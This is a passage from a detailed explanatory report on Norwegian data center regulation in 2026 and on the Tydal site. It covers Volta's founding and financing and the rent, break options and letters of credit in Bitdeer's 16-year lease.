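Separately, in April 2026 Statnett proposed stricter requirements for how far a project must have progressed to hold a place in the queue. STACK Infrastructure, a data center company with two sites in Oslo, supported the aim in *Innspill til strengere modenhetskrav for forbrusktilknytninger* (2026). A change to the Energy Act also concerns customers who reserve capacity and do not use it. According to the law firm CMS, even a site that is already connected may lose capacity reserved for a later phase, and having invested in that phase is not enough to keep it.

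In late August, Tung was still rejecting a licensing system, saying it would add bureaucracy and weaken investment, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Danmark, Nederland, Irland og Finland stiller strengere krav til datasentre enn Norge* (2026). Torgeir Micaelsen replaced her in September, and on November 9 the government announced that it would introduce such a system. The energy minister, Terje Aasland, said it was no longer possible or desirable to supply every data center that wanted to come to Norway, according to Norway's News in English's *New data center licensing aims to preserve power supplies* (2026). The government plans to present the requirements by the autumn of 2027 and is unlikely to license mining, so the system may serve the same purpose as the ban announced in 2025.

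According to Tveitdal, Micaelsen told reporters that most people would agree that a data center running health records or the tax system is useful and that a bitcoin mine isn't, but he conceded that it was difficult to draw the line between them. An AI data center that serves a foreign company falls somewhere between the two. In *Norge trenger datasentre*, its own summary, the Labour Party (Arbeiderpartiet) includes AI development among the purposes it wants to support, but does not specify whose AI it means.

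Also on November 9, Statnett stopped granting new grid reservations to data centers until August 1, 2027, at the latest. It wants to use the pause to write technical rules on how quickly a data center may change its power use and when it should disconnect during a disturbance. The pause does not affect existing connections, and sites whose technical design Statnett has already approved can still connect, according to Evertiq's *Norge stoppar ytterligare datacenter från att ansluta till elnätet* (2026). Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026) adds that applications to connect directly to the 420-kilovolt grid are also on hold.

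The freeze also affects some projects whose developers thought their power was secure. Sævold (2026) explains in *Forvirret av datasenter-frysen?* that whether a project is affected depends on how far it has come. Four days later, Sævold reported that only six of the 24 reservations with a connection date before August 1 can go ahead as normal.

### How the rules affect Tydal

The registration duty applies to Tydal because of its size. The measures against mining should no longer affect the site, since the mining machines are gone. The conversion may also lower its tax bill. At the 2023 rates, the tax on the power for Volta's halls would be about 180 million kroner ($19 million) a year lower for other data center work than for mining. The saving would now be smaller because Norway has since lowered the ordinary rate, and it depends on whether the discount for data centers still exists.

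The freeze's effect on Tydal is harder to judge. Tydal has had a grid connection since 2022 and has an agreement for 180 megawatts and NVE's license for the second phase, which suggests that it can continue. But Statnett is concerned about how data centers behave on the grid, and GPU halls behave very differently from a mine with a steady load. If the conversion needs a new technical approval and Bitdeer did not have one by November 9, the connection could be delayed. It is unclear whether Tydal is among the 24 reservations.

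Bryhni, the chairman of Tydal Data Center, called the eight-month pause "an eternity in the AI industry", according to Sævold. This does not mean that his own site has to wait. A week later, Viseth still described him as leading the conversion and did not mention a stop.

The planned licensing system is more likely to affect the 47 megawatts that Bitdeer is keeping for itself than Volta's capacity. Volta's halls are due by the end of March 2027. Bitdeer's own two halls are due in the second half of that year, around the time the government wants to present the new requirements. Nejad (2026) reports in *Åpner for inngrep i eksisterende datasentre* that the Socialist Left Party wants every unbuilt project to wait for the new system. This demand could have some influence because the government depends on other parties to pass its budget. It is also undecided whether data centers already in operation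 will need a license.

### Jobs, local income and electricity bills

Critics complain that data centers use a great deal of power and employ few people after construction. According to Evertiq, a Norwegian report cited by Bloomberg reached the same conclusion and found that foreign companies own about 90% of the capacity. Norway's News in English reports that some subcontractors on the building sites have broken Norwegian labor law.

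Tydal is expected to provide 100 jobs, or about 63 for each terawatt-hour that the whole campus could use in a year. This is low, but some of Norway's traditional industry also employs few people for the power it uses. Norsk Hydro's aluminum smelter at Sunndal employs roughly 700 people and uses around 6 terawatt-hours a year, or a little under 120 jobs per terawatt-hour. By this rough measure, Tydal would support about half as many jobs as the smelter for the same power, though a smelter also supports the companies that make things from its metal.

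The data center industry emphasizes construction spending. Reynir Johannesson, head of the trade association Norsk datasenterindustri, told Digi.no (*Dobbel datasenterbrems vekker reaksjoner*, 2026) that companies invest billions of kroner in Norwegian data centers every month and that most of the money goes to suppliers. He argued that other countries will get the data centers if Norway becomes less attractive. Abelia, an employers' association for technology companies, objects most to retroactive rules, which it believes would damage Norway's reputation as a safe place to invest.

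Both sides agree that the queue is a problem. Johannesson pointed out that Poland cut its queue by 90% within months by making applicants put down money. Tore Strandskog of NHO, Norway's largest employers' organization, argues that a queue fee and minimum progress requirements for projects could clear the Norwegian queue in months, while licensing would take years (Strandskog (2026), in *Datasenterkøen kan ryddes allerede nå*). This seems right for speculative projects, which would leave if waiting cost money. A fee would not help the government choose between two serious projects competing for the last hundred megawatts.

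A municipality's main direct income from a data center is property tax, because company tax goes to the state. The maximum annual rate for commercial property is 0.7% of its value, excluding machinery. If all of the $500 million that Bitdeer still had to spend at Tydal in August became taxable value, the municipality could collect at most $3.5 million a year from it, or about $4,500 per inhabitant. The real figure is probably much lower, because much of the money is for cooling and electrical equipment.

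Closing a bitcoin mine can raise local electricity bills. When one at Stokmarknes in northern Norway closed in September 2024, neighbors who had complained about its noise were relieved, but the local grid company, Noranett, lost about a fifth of its income. Its costs stayed much the same, so it warned households to expect an extra 2,500 to 3,000 kroner a year. A large, steady customer can keep other customers' bills down while the grid has spare capacity. But if a new customer makes an expensive new line necessary, other customers may have to share the cost, which is why Labour wants large users to pay more of the costs they cause. Data centers also raise the price of power by adding to demand, and energy officials warned in the autumn of 2026 that Norway could face a shortage within a few years if the boom continued.

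Other industries compete for the same grid connections. In 2023 the ammunition maker Nammo complained that it could not get power to expand its factory in eastern Norway because a new data center, whose main customer was TikTok, had taken the region's spare capacity. Norway usually served customers roughly in the order they applied, which gave the data center priority over the ammunition factory during a war in Europe. The case did much to make grid priority a political issue.

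Supporters of licensing also object to secrecy. According to Schjødt, the Socialist Left said in its proposal that municipalities often don't know who a data center's customers are, and called this untenable. Tydal is an example, since neither Bitdeer nor Volta named Anthropic when they announced the project.

### Tydal's share of Norway's electricity

At full load, Volta's 133 megawatts of halls would use about 1.17 terawatt-hours a year. That is about 0.8% of Norway's annual consumption of roughly 140 terawatt-hours, and about as much as 73,000 Norwegian households use. The whole 180-megawatt campus would use up to 1.58 terawatt-hours, or 1.1%. Digi.no reports that Google's new data center at Skien could use about 2.1 terawatt-hours a year.

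Tydal's share of data center consumption is much larger. Schjødt and BAHR both put the current consumption of all Norwegian data centers at about 2 terawatt-hours a year, and Volta's halls alone could use 58% of that amount. Part of this replaces what the bitcoin mine used before. Real consumption will also be lower than the maximum. The 800 megawatts now connected would use 7 terawatt-hours a year at full load, about three and a half times the law firms' figure.

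Forecasts for 2030 range from the government's 6 terawatt-hours to the 8 to 10 that Schjødt and BAHR cite. Volta's halls at full load would account for 12% to 20% of the total, depending on the forecast. The effect on prices depends more on electricity supply and demand in central Norway than on any national percentage, because the lines between the price areas are often full.

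## How Volta was founded and how it works, January to August 2026

Ricard Boada set up Volta in January 2026 with £1 of share capital, according to company filings cited in *Six-month-old Volta strikes $10bn deal with Anthropic* (Young, 2026). By August, investors valued it at $2.4 billion.

### Founders, directors and headquarters

Boada, 33, left the asset manager Brookfield in the same month. He had been a senior vice-president in its infrastructure group, where his deals included a $5 billion partnership with Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that can power data centers on site. His co-founder, Sofia Gumuzio, also came from Brookfield and is Volta's chief corporate development officer. Raghuram and Xu credit the two with building Brookfield's AI infrastructure business, and say that Boada knows how to finance and develop data centers and that Gumuzio has the contacts for land and power.

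Raghuram and Xu are investors in Volta and, according to Young, also sit on its board, so their description of the company comes from two of its directors.

Volta may have two more founders, Patrick McGregor and Tristan Helmich. An unverified draft of a Volta website, apparently from May 2026, lists them as co-founders, but the draft contains placeholder claims, and coverage of the August launch mentions only Boada and Gumuzio.

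Volta is based in London. Young, working from the filings, describes it as a London start-up, and the company says its roughly 100 employees work in London, Palo Alto and New York. Forkast calls it a Singapore company, but probably confused it with its landlord, Bitdeer, which is based there. Volta may not have to file its first accounts until the end of September 2027. Until then, outsiders have to rely on what Volta, its investors and its landlord choose to publish.

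### What Volta took over from Genesis Cloud

Boada and Gumuzio knew how to finance infrastructure, but Volta also needed people who could run a cloud. It found them at Genesis Cloud, a small company in Munich that had rented out GPUs since 2018. Raghuram and Xu write that Volta acquired the team, while StorageReview's *Volta Comes Out of Stealth With a $10B AI Lab Partnership* says Volta acquired the technology.

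Bizety's *The Fall of Neocloud Provider Genesis Cloud* reports that the German company was in liquidation. Bizety is a small trade blog whose only sources were a Reddit post and the company's homepage, but the homepage gave the company's name with "i.L.", the German abbreviation for a firm in liquidation. This is consistent with the sale to Volta if Volta bought the useful parts of a failing company. It is unclear whether the liquidation began before or after the sale, and the price is not public.

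Genesis Cloud, like the halls at Tydal, began in cryptocurrency. Stefan Schiefer, then its chief executive, said on a podcast by the law firm Hogan Lovells that the founders of the mining company Genesis Mining wanted to use GPUs for machine learning as well as mining. Genesis Cloud started with consumer graphics cards and moved to professional AI chips after generative AI took off in 2022. It had a data center in Norway from 2022.

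The team had built a public cloud and software for managing "bare-metal" clusters, both of which Volta can use. The public cloud lets customers sign up and rent GPUs by the hour, and runs on Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for distributing programs over many computers. In a bare-metal cluster, the customer gets whole machines and installs its own programs on them. Large AI labs usually want bare metal, so the cluster software is probably the part that matters at Tydal. The public cloud would be more useful to smaller customers.

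Genesis Cloud claimed over 20,000 customers in its exhibitor's entry for a trade fair (The AI Summit London's *Genesis Cloud*), but Bizety counted just 24 employees on LinkedIn and $6.6 million in funding. Tydal could hold about 35,000 GPUs, and keeping that many linked and running for one lab is a different job from renting GPUs to thousands of small users. Volta has since hired many more people but has not said how many of them have run a cluster of that size.

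Genesis Cloud's price list also shows the risk in renting out GPUs by the hour. In April 2022 it cut the price of an RTX 3090, a consumer card, from $1.70 an hour to $1.30, and by March 2023 it was charging $0.70. The cheaper RTX 3080 went from $1.10 to $0.30 over the same period. Some of the drop was probably a one-off, because the end of Ethereum mining in September 2022 left miners with surplus graphics cards. Still, a company that had borrowed money to buy those cards would have been in trouble. A multi-year customer contract at an agreed price protects Volta from this, as long as the customer keeps paying.

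### The $300 million from investors

Volta's launch announcement of August 4 covered a seed round, which is a company's earliest outside funding, and a Series A, usually its first large round. Verdict's *Volta secures AI lab partnership* gives $300 million as the total for both. Latham & Watkins, the law firm that advised Andreessen Horowitz, attributes the whole $300 million to the Series A in *Latham Advises a16z on Volta’s US$300 Million Series A* (2026), which would mean the seed funding was additional.

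Accounts also differ on who led the investment. Latham & Watkins and Verdict name Andreessen Horowitz and the technology investor Altimeter. PYMNTS, citing Volta's press release, adds Azora and Nvidia as co-leaders. Azora may have led the seed round, since the draft website from May described Volta as "Backed by Azora", but this is a guess. All four are shareholders, along with Matter Venture Partners and Michael Dell's family office. Some reports just write "Dell" for the family office, which invests his private fortune and is separate from the computer maker Dell Technologies.

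According to Forkast, the $2.4 billion valuation is "post-money", meaning it includes the new cash. If investors bought all $300 million of shares at that price, they own a combined 12.5% of Volta. The seed investors probably paid less per share, so the true figure is likely higher.

This money can pay for staff, software and deposits, but not for a data center full of chips. In August, JPMorgan was gauging lenders' interest in a loan almost 17 times as large.

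### What Azora's $5 billion is

Azora is a Spanish investment firm, founded in 2003, that manages property and infrastructure for other investors. It had €14.6 billion under management in 2025, according to Capital Riesgo's *Azora to invest 2 billion in Zaragoza data centre*, and Volta now puts the figure at more than $20 billion. Together the two companies have set up an "AI Infrastructure Program" of $5 billion. Descriptions of this money conflict:

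| Source | Description of the $5 billion |
|---|---|
| StorageReview, on Volta's announcement | financing the program is "intended to provide" for future sites |
| Raghuram and Xu | project equity, with bank debt alongside it |
| Stanciuc | a pool that Azora arranged from a mix of banks |

StorageReview also calls the money "non-dilutive", which means that Volta's existing shareholders keep their percentages. This could describe either debt or equity, because they keep their percentages both when a bank lends to a project and when Azora buys a share of the project instead of a share of Volta. The conflict is that Raghuram and Xu describe equity, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia and Dell back AI cloud startup Volta at a $2.4bn valuation*, describes what sounds like debt.

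Azora's contribution is more likely to be equity. Raghuram and Xu should know, since they are directors of Volta, and Economía Digital's *El nuevo negocio de Azora con Nvidia* (2026) describes Azora as investing directly in Nvidia GPUs, as an owner would. Stanciuc may have combined Azora's equity with the bank loans that are supposed to accompany it.

It makes a big difference whether the $5 billion includes those loans. Suppose that banks lend $4 for every $1 of equity. If the whole $5 billion is equity, it could support $25 billion of projects. If the $5 billion is the total, only $1 billion of it is equity. (The ratio is an assumption for the sake of the example.)

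There is no published figure for how much investors have committed. The phrase "intended to provide" suggests that the $5 billion is a target. That sum would be up to a quarter of everything Azora manages, so Azora probably has to raise much of it from other investors first. Raghuram and Xu write that the program lets Volta go from one project to the next without raising new equity, but that will be true only once investors have committed the money.

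The program is also for future sites, and Tydal may not be one of them. Raghuram and Xu say Volta has found project equity for Norway, but they don't say from whom.

### How a project comes together

Volta says it "develops, finances, builds and operates" AI data centers. A project goes through five steps, which Tydal illustrates.

1. Volta finds a customer willing to sign for several years. At Tydal this is an AI lab, reportedly Anthropic.
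2. It secures a site that already has power. At Tydal it rents one, and the landlord pays for converting the halls.
3. It assembles the money for that site. Investors put in equity, banks lend the larger part, and credit support covers obligations that a young company could not guarantee on its own. The banks' planned support for the rent at Tydal is an example.
4. It buys the computers. Volta has chosen Dell Technologies, which says that the Norwegian site will use its PowerEdge XE9812 servers and its installation services, according to StorageReview.
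5. It runs the cluster and collects the customer's payments. Operating costs and lenders normally come first, and the equity investors get what is left.

A bank won't lend without a customer contract, a customer won't sign without a site and a delivery date, and a landlord won't spend hundreds of millions on halls for a tenant with no money. Volta's main service is to get all of them to sign agreements that take effect together, which is why the lease that Bitdeer disclosed in June still depended on the tenant's arrangements with its customer and suppliers.

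The other service is cheaper financing. Volta's rates are not public, but suppose for illustration that venture investors want a return of 25% a year, infrastructure investors want 15% and banks want 8%. Financing a site with 80% bank debt and 20% infrastructure equity would then cost 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 15 = 9.4% a year, well under half the cost of venture money. Banks will accept the low rate only if the customer's payments look safe, so a weaker customer makes the financing more expensive.

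Volta calls itself "fully vertically integrated", which overstates its role at Tydal. Bitdeer owns the campus, DCI is converting it, Dell supplies the servers and Nvidia supplies the chips. Volta handles the contracts and financing, and will operate the cloud once the site is running.

### The pipeline of more than one gigawatt

Volta also announced a "near-term" pipeline of over 1 gigawatt in North America and Europe, and it aims to have several gigawatts running by 2030. Tydal, the first site, accounts for about 130 megawatts.

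The Decoder writes that Volta has "secured" the gigawatt. CFi.CN's *英伟达戴尔投资AI云公司Volta估值24亿美元* (2026), a short Chinese news item, says the same and adds that Volta plans sites in Texas and Wyoming. But a pipeline is not necessarily secured, because it can include sites where the developer is still talking to the landowner as well as sites with a signed grid agreement. Volta declined to answer Young's questions about the status of its projects, so apart from Tydal, the gigawatt is best read as an ambition.

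### What it means to be an Nvidia Cloud Partner

Volta calls itself an "NVIDIA Cloud Partner" in its release, *Volta Emerges From Stealth With $10 Billion AI Lab Partnership* (2026). This is Nvidia's partner category for companies that sell cloud services on its hardware. Partners generally get technical support, access to Nvidia's software and reference designs, and some joint marketing. The label is useful to a new company mainly because it shows customers that Nvidia knows the firm and will help it build.

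Nvidia became a shareholder in Volta by investing, not through the label. The label also does not oblige Nvidia to repay Volta's debts or buy its unused capacity. Any firm delivery date for Volta's chips would be set in its purchase contracts, which are not public.

Nvidia offers some cloud companies financial help under a different scheme. It supports a company's credit in return for a share of the revenue from the supported capacity, on top of the ordinary price of the hardware, according to Nvidia's *NVIDIA Unlocks AI Compute at Scale*. Volta does not seem to use this scheme in Norway, since Raghuram and Xu say the project has no Nvidia backstop.

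### Whether Volta helps companies with weak balance sheets

Raghuram and Xu present Volta as "the neocloud for Little Tech", their firm's name for startups that compete with the technology giants. They argue that lenders demand long customer contracts. Amazon or Microsoft can credibly promise to pay for five years, but a startup that raises money for 18 months at a time can't. Most large neoclouds therefore sell their capacity to the giants, and startups wait or pay more for what is left. Volta is supposed to change this by arranging the credit support itself, so customers don't have to bring a guarantor.

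The diagnosis is convincing, but it comes from investors who profit if Volta grows and whose firm also funds many of the startups that want cheaper computing.

Volta's first deal is poor evidence that it will help startups get compute. If Bloomberg is right that the customer is Anthropic, the $10 billion comes from one of the largest AI labs in the world, which has several other suppliers to choose from. If the full sum is for Tydal, the data center may have little or no capacity left for startups to rent.

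Volta does list frontier labs among its intended customers, and Anthropic is not a hyperscaler. Arranging a project of this size without a guarantee from a technology giant would be an achievement. Starting with a customer that banks will accept also makes sense. A company with one working site will find it easier to borrow for a second, and could then set aside part of that site for smaller customers.

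Even then, someone has to bear the loss if a startup goes bankrupt in the second year of a five-year contract. Credit support moves that risk to a bank or an investor, who will charge for it. Volta could reduce the risk by pooling many small customers or by renting a bankrupt startup's GPUs to someone else. Renting them out again works well while chips are scarce, but badly if prices fall as they did for Genesis Cloud's cards. A long contract with a small company, at close to the price a large lab pays, would be much better evidence for the claim, but Volta had not announced one as of August.

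### Nvidia as investor and supplier

Nvidia owns part of Volta, and Volta will spend much of its money on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has made similar investments elsewhere. It took part in a $2 billion round for Nscale, the neocloud at Glomfjord and Narvik, and announced a "significant investment" in the AI lab Thinking Machines alongside the lab's plan to use Vera Rubin systems. It has also agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, according to de la Maza in *NVentures backs Anthropic as Microsoft funds Claude on Azure*. At Tydal, Nvidia would therefore supply the chips, own part of the company that buys them and invest in the company that uses them.

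Critics call such deals circular because Nvidia buys shares in a customer, the customer spends the cash on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia reports the money as revenue. Sales then look healthier than they would if every buyer had to find its own funds. Other investors may also take Nvidia's stake as a sign that an expert has examined the business and likes it, although Nvidia would gain from the chip sales even if the shares did badly.

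For Volta alone, the amounts are too small for this to be much of a problem. If Nvidia had supplied the entire $300 million and Volta had spent it all on chips, that would be only 6% of the $5 billion that JPMorgan is trying to raise. Banks and other outside investors, which don't sell chips, have to provide most of the money. Nvidia can also argue that suppliers in many industries help their customers buy, and that the practice is sound if the final user needs the product and can pay for it.

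Nvidia's investment in Anthropic is harder to dismiss, because its maximum is as large as the whole reported contract with Volta. Anthropic has other sources of money and spends it on many things, including chips that compete with Nvidia's, so nobody can trace Nvidia's dollars to Tydal. But if demand for AI fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips, and its shares in both Volta and Anthropic would lose value at the same time. A lender to Volta should therefore give little weight to Nvidia being a shareholder and look at whether Anthropic can pay for six years.

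Nvidia's stake could also influence what Volta buys. Volta plans to develop its sites with DSX, Nvidia's platform for designing AI data centers, which would make it harder to switch to another company's chips later. The two companies have no known exclusive agreement. In return, Volta may hope for better access to scarce chips than a company its age would normally get, although neither side has announced such a promise. Michael Dell is in a similar position on a smaller scale.

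## Bitdeer's 16-year lease to Volta, June to August 2026

Bitdeer disclosed the lease on June 29, 2026, five weeks before Volta launched publicly. In its notice, Bitdeer (2026) did not name the tenant or give the price or the size of the space. It warned that the lease might never take effect because it still depended on the tenant's arrangements with its customer and suppliers. Bitdeer's shares fell about 7% that day, according to The Block's *Bitdeer stock pops and drops on $4.7 billion AI data center lease* (2026).

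Bitdeer promised to publish the terms once the lease took effect, which it expected within a month. It published them 36 days later, on August 4. Volta announced its $10 billion agreement with an AI lab the same day, and Bitdeer named Dell as the technology provider, so the customer and at least one major supplier were in place. In the August release, Bitdeer wrote only that it "has executed" the lease, which was already true in June. But the lease had very probably taken effect by August 4, because Bitdeer had made that a condition of publishing the terms.

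Volta had not yet arranged the banks' support for its rent. Bitdeer can terminate the lease if Volta misses certain milestones for arranging that support. Bitdeer has not published the milestones or their dates.

On Bitdeer's August 10 call, an analyst asked why the company had chosen Volta. Haris Basit, the chief strategy officer, cited Volta's financing, its customer and how quickly it could move, which mattered because the site was only months from opening. He also called the commercial terms "very favorable", according to the transcript. Basit was defending the choice to shareholders, but his reasons make sense. Volta had no record as a tenant, so Bitdeer had to rely on the strength of Volta's customer and banks.

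### What Volta rents

The lease covers four data halls with 121 IT megawatts. Bitdeer is to deliver them in two phases of 60.5 IT megawatts each, with target dates of December 31, 2026 and March 31, 2027. The site table in Bitdeer's second-quarter results (Bitdeer, 2026) lists each phase at 66.5 gross megawatts.

Bitdeer kept the remaining 47 gross megawatts at Tydal. Basit said it did so because it saw "significant potential upside" in using them for its own AI cloud, although it had not made a final decision. He added that Volta was very interested in expanding the relationship. Sandmark's *Bitdeer Tripled Its Mining Revenue, Lost Money on Every Line* (2026) points out that Bitdeer will be both Volta's landlord and its competitor if it uses the two other halls for its cloud.

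Bitdeer calls the contract a "modified gross" lease. In a gross lease, the landlord pays a building's running costs out of the rent, while in a net lease the tenant pays most of them separately. Volta pays Bitdeer a combined charge for rent and services, and Bitdeer uses part of it to operate the halls, insure them and pay property tax. Volta also reimburses Bitdeer for the full cost of electricity.

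Bitdeer expects a net operating income margin of about 90%, which is the share of the combined charge it keeps after these running costs. The profit margin will be much lower, because this figure is calculated before deducting head-office costs, depreciation and interest. Benchmark analyst Mark Palmer estimated average revenue of $294 million a year and net operating income of $264 million, The Block reports. Those estimates imply that running the halls will cost about $30 million a year.

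Because Volta reimburses Bitdeer for electricity, it carries the risk of higher power prices. It also pays for the 12 megawatts that go to cooling and electrical losses. At full load these would use about 105 million kilowatt-hours a year, costing around €3 million at central Norway's average wholesale price in 2024. Bitdeer operates the cooling but would not save money by making it more efficient. Data center leases often deal with this by limiting how much overhead the landlord can charge for, but Bitdeer has not said whether this one does.

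### The rent year by year

Bitdeer published the average rent over 16 years, $202 per IT kilowatt per month, and the annual increase of 3%. The starting rent follows from these. With that increase, the average over 16 years is 1.26 times the first year's rent, so Volta starts at about $160. The first year's rent for all four halls is then

121,000 kilowatts × $160 × 12 months = $232 million

and the total over N years is

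$232 million × (1.03^N − 1) ÷ 0.03

| Year of the lease | Rent per IT kilowatt per month | Rent for the year | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $160 | $232 million | $0.23 billion |
| 6 | $185 | $269 million | $1.50 billion |
| 10 | $209 | $303 million | $2.66 billion |
| 16 | $249 | $362 million | $4.68 billion |
| 24, if Volta extends | $316 | $459 million | $8.00 billion |

The totals for 16 and 24 years match Bitdeer's $4.7 billion and $8.0 billion, so the starting rent of $160 is probably right to within about a dollar. The 24-year match also suggests that the rent keeps rising by 3% a year during the extension, with no adjustment to market rents.

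Bitdeer also advertises average revenue of $2.4 million a year per IT megawatt. That average is correct for the whole term, but the first-year figure is $1.9 million, so using the average for 2027 would overstate that year's rent by about a quarter.

Rent for calendar year 2027 should be lower still, because the second phase is due three months after the first. If Volta starts paying for each phase on its target date, Bitdeer will collect about $203 million that year. A one-month delay in either phase would postpone about $9.7 million of rent. Bitdeer may also owe Volta compensation for late delivery, but it has not published any such terms.

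Digi.no's figure of 55 billion kroner for the first 16 years, 10 billion more than Evertiq's, is almost certainly wrong. An outdated exchange rate doesn't explain the difference, because Digi.no's figure for 24 years fits the rate used elsewhere in the same article. Electricity could plausibly add 10 billion kroner over 16 years, but the 24-year figure would then have to include it too. The simplest explanation is a mistyped digit, either in the article or in the Tydal Data Center announcement it cites.

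### Leaving after ten years, or staying for 24

Volta can leave the lease without a fee at the end of year ten. By then it will have paid $2.66 billion, so the other $2 billion of the advertised $4.7 billion depends on Volta choosing to stay. Palmer likewise put the committed part at about $2.7 billion.

Bitdeer included this exit right in the list of terms in its August 4 release, though not in the headline or the opening summary. Sandmark incorrectly reported that the announcement had left it out. The words "no fee" imply that Volta would have to pay to leave earlier, but the amount is not public. It is also unclear whether Volta can leave only at the ten-year point or at any time after it. Bitdeer can be sure of a tenant for the last six years only if the right is limited to the ten-year point and Volta doesn't use it.

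The later years make up a smaller share of the lease's value than of its total rent, because money due far in the future is worth less today. At an assumed discount rate of 8% a year, the full 16 years of rent are worth about $2.5 billion at the start of the lease, of which the first ten years account for about $1.75 billion. The last six years, which depend on Volta staying, make up 29% of the discounted value, compared with 43% of the undiscounted total.

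Volta also has the option to extend the lease once, by eight years. If the 3% increases continue, the rent in year 17 would be about $257 per kilowatt per month. If market rents are higher than that in the early 2040s because powered halls are scarce, Volta can extend and keep the cheaper space. Volta can also leave after year ten if rents have fallen by the mid-2030s or if new computers no longer fit halls designed for Nvidia's 2026 racks. Bitdeer has no known right to raise the rent above the schedule or to end the lease early for a better tenant.

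A tenant normally pays for such options in some form, often through a higher rent. They also matter to anyone who lends to Bitdeer against the lease. Sandmark asked whether lenders would value a 16-year lease less if it had a break at year ten. Bitdeer answered that it did not expect "any meaningful impact" on its borrowing plans, but did not say how lenders value the last six years.

### The letters of credit

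Bitdeer expects banks to support Volta's obligations under the lease with about $1.3 billion in letters of credit. These protect Bitdeer if Volta fails to pay, though some accounts of the deal wrongly describe them as security for Anthropic's contract. If Anthropic stopped paying Volta and Volta then missed its rent, the banks would pay Bitdeer's subsidiary. Volta's lenders, who financed the computers, would receive nothing from the letters.

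With a letter of credit, the bank itself promises to pay the landlord. Ordinarily, once the landlord presents the documents that the letter requires, such as a statement that the tenant has defaulted, the bank has to pay even if the tenant disputes the debt or has gone bankrupt. Bitdeer would therefore depend on the credit of a large bank instead of that of a company founded in January 2026. Basit emphasized that he expected the letters to come from banks with high credit ratings.

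After paying under a letter, a bank demands the money from its client. The client here is presumably Volta, but the $300 million it raised from investors would cover less than a quarter of the $1.3 billion. When a client has too little money, banks usually ask for collateral or a guarantee from a financially stronger party, or they share the risk with other lenders. Volta has not disclosed who would repay the banks. Raghuram and Xu wrote that there was no backstop from a hyperscaler or Nvidia, which would rule out the most obvious guarantors.

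Volta presumably also pays for the letters. Banks charge an annual fee on the amount they promise, and they charge more to clients they consider riskier. At an illustrative rate of 2%, $1.3 billion in letters would cost $26 million a year, or 11% of the first year's rent.

Palmer calculated that the letters' $1.3 billion equals about 28% of the lease's full value, or four and a half years of average rent. Since the rent starts below the average, the letters would cover the first five and a quarter years. They also equal almost half of what Volta owes up to year ten.

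If the letters of credit keep their full value of $1.3 billion, they will cover a growing share of the remaining rent as Volta pays, and after about five and a half years they would cover all the rent still due before the break. The rent for years seven to ten, after Anthropic's contract reportedly ends, comes to $1.16 billion. The banks and companies may have chosen $1.3 billion to cover those years, but this is a guess. Letters of credit often need yearly renewal, and their value can shrink on an agreed schedule. Neither the duration of these letters nor any such schedule is public.

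Bitdeer named affiliates of JPMorgan and "another top-tier global financial institution" as arrangers. An arranger organizes the credit but doesn't necessarily issue all of it, so other banks may issue some of it.

The second institution is probably Goldman Sachs, though Bitdeer still did not name it when Sandmark asked in August about the letters. In the Norwegian press release, quoted by Digi.no, Bitdeer's chief executive, Jihan Wu, named JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs among the company's partners in building the data center. The English release has a similar statement from the chief financial officer, Michael Potter, that does not mention Goldman. In October the two banks sold a loan for Volta together, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan, Goldman boost yield on Volta AI loan to lure investors* (2026).

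JPMorgan advised Volta on the lease and helped sell Volta's loan, and its affiliates are helping to arrange the letters that protect Volta's landlord. It earns fees from these transactions, so it has an interest in seeing them all completed, but any letter it issues itself would put its own money at risk.

The letters were not yet in place on August 4. Bitdeer's operating update for July, published later in August and reproduced by Webull, still described the support as "expected". Bitdeer's answer to Sandmark, reported on August 13, also mentioned conditions. No date of issue has become public since.

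According to 24/7 Wall St., the lease was still among the highlights of Bitdeer's third-quarter results on November 10. Bitdeer had evidently not used its right to terminate. This is weak evidence that the letters were on schedule, because the deadline may not have arrived or Bitdeer may have preferred to give Volta more time. With the halls almost ready, replacing the tenant would have been costly for Bitdeer too.

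### How the rent compares with other miners' leases

Several American bitcoin miners have also rented space to AI companies. Their leases differ in size and length, so rent per IT kilowatt per month is a better basis for comparison than the advertised totals.

Hut 8, a bitcoin miner turned data center developer, provides the closest comparison. In December 2025 it leased 245 IT megawatts at its River Bend site in Louisiana to the neocloud Fluidstack for about $7.0 billion over 15 years. Anthropic is the end user there as well. The average rent is

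$7.0 billion ÷ (245,000 kilowatts × 180 months) = $159 per kilowatt per month

Tydal's average of $202 is 27% higher than River Bend's, partly because Volta's rent includes services, while Fluidstack pays nearly all of River Bend's running costs separately. Subtracting the 10% that Bitdeer expects to spend on running costs lowers Tydal's average to about $182, still around 15% above River Bend's.

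The higher rent has several possible explanations. Tydal was due to open within months of the announcement, and AI companies pay more for capacity that is available sooner. Volta is a new company and has the right to leave after ten years. It also signed half a year after Fluidstack, when demand for AI computing had grown further. The published terms do not show how much each factor contributed, but they support Basit's remark that they favored Bitdeer, at least on price.

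Core Scientific, another American miner, had colocation revenue of $215.4 million in the third quarter of 2026 and was already billing for 485 megawatts, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). That works out to about $148 per kilowatt per month. It should be compared with Tydal's starting rent of $160, since the $202 average includes increases up to the 2040s.

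The $148 figure is rough. Core Scientific's colocation revenue rose by almost 60% from the previous quarter, so some of the 485 megawatts probably did not earn rent for the full three months. If an average of 400 megawatts earned rent, the rate would be about $180. If the revenue includes reimbursed electricity, the true rent would be lower. Tydal's starting rent is therefore in the normal range, and could be above or below Core Scientific's.

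Hut 8 signed a larger lease in May 2026, for a data center at Beacon Point in Texas. It is worth at least $9.8 billion over 15 years and $25.1 billion if the tenant uses all three of its five-year extensions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). If the rent rises 3% a year, a lease worth $9.8 billion over 15 years would bring in $25.1 billion over 30, matching that total. Hut 8 therefore seems to have agreed to the same yearly increase as Bitdeer, which also continues through any extensions in both leases. The lease may cover only part of the 1 gigawatt approved for the site, so dividing its value by that capacity would not give a meaningful rent.

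The three leases differ most in what secures the landlord's rent. Hut 8 did not name its tenant at Beacon Point but described it as a "high-investment-grade company", which can borrow cheaply on its own credit. At River Bend, Google guarantees Fluidstack's payments for the whole 15-year base term. At Tydal, the banks' planned support is worth about 28% of the lease's 16-year total.

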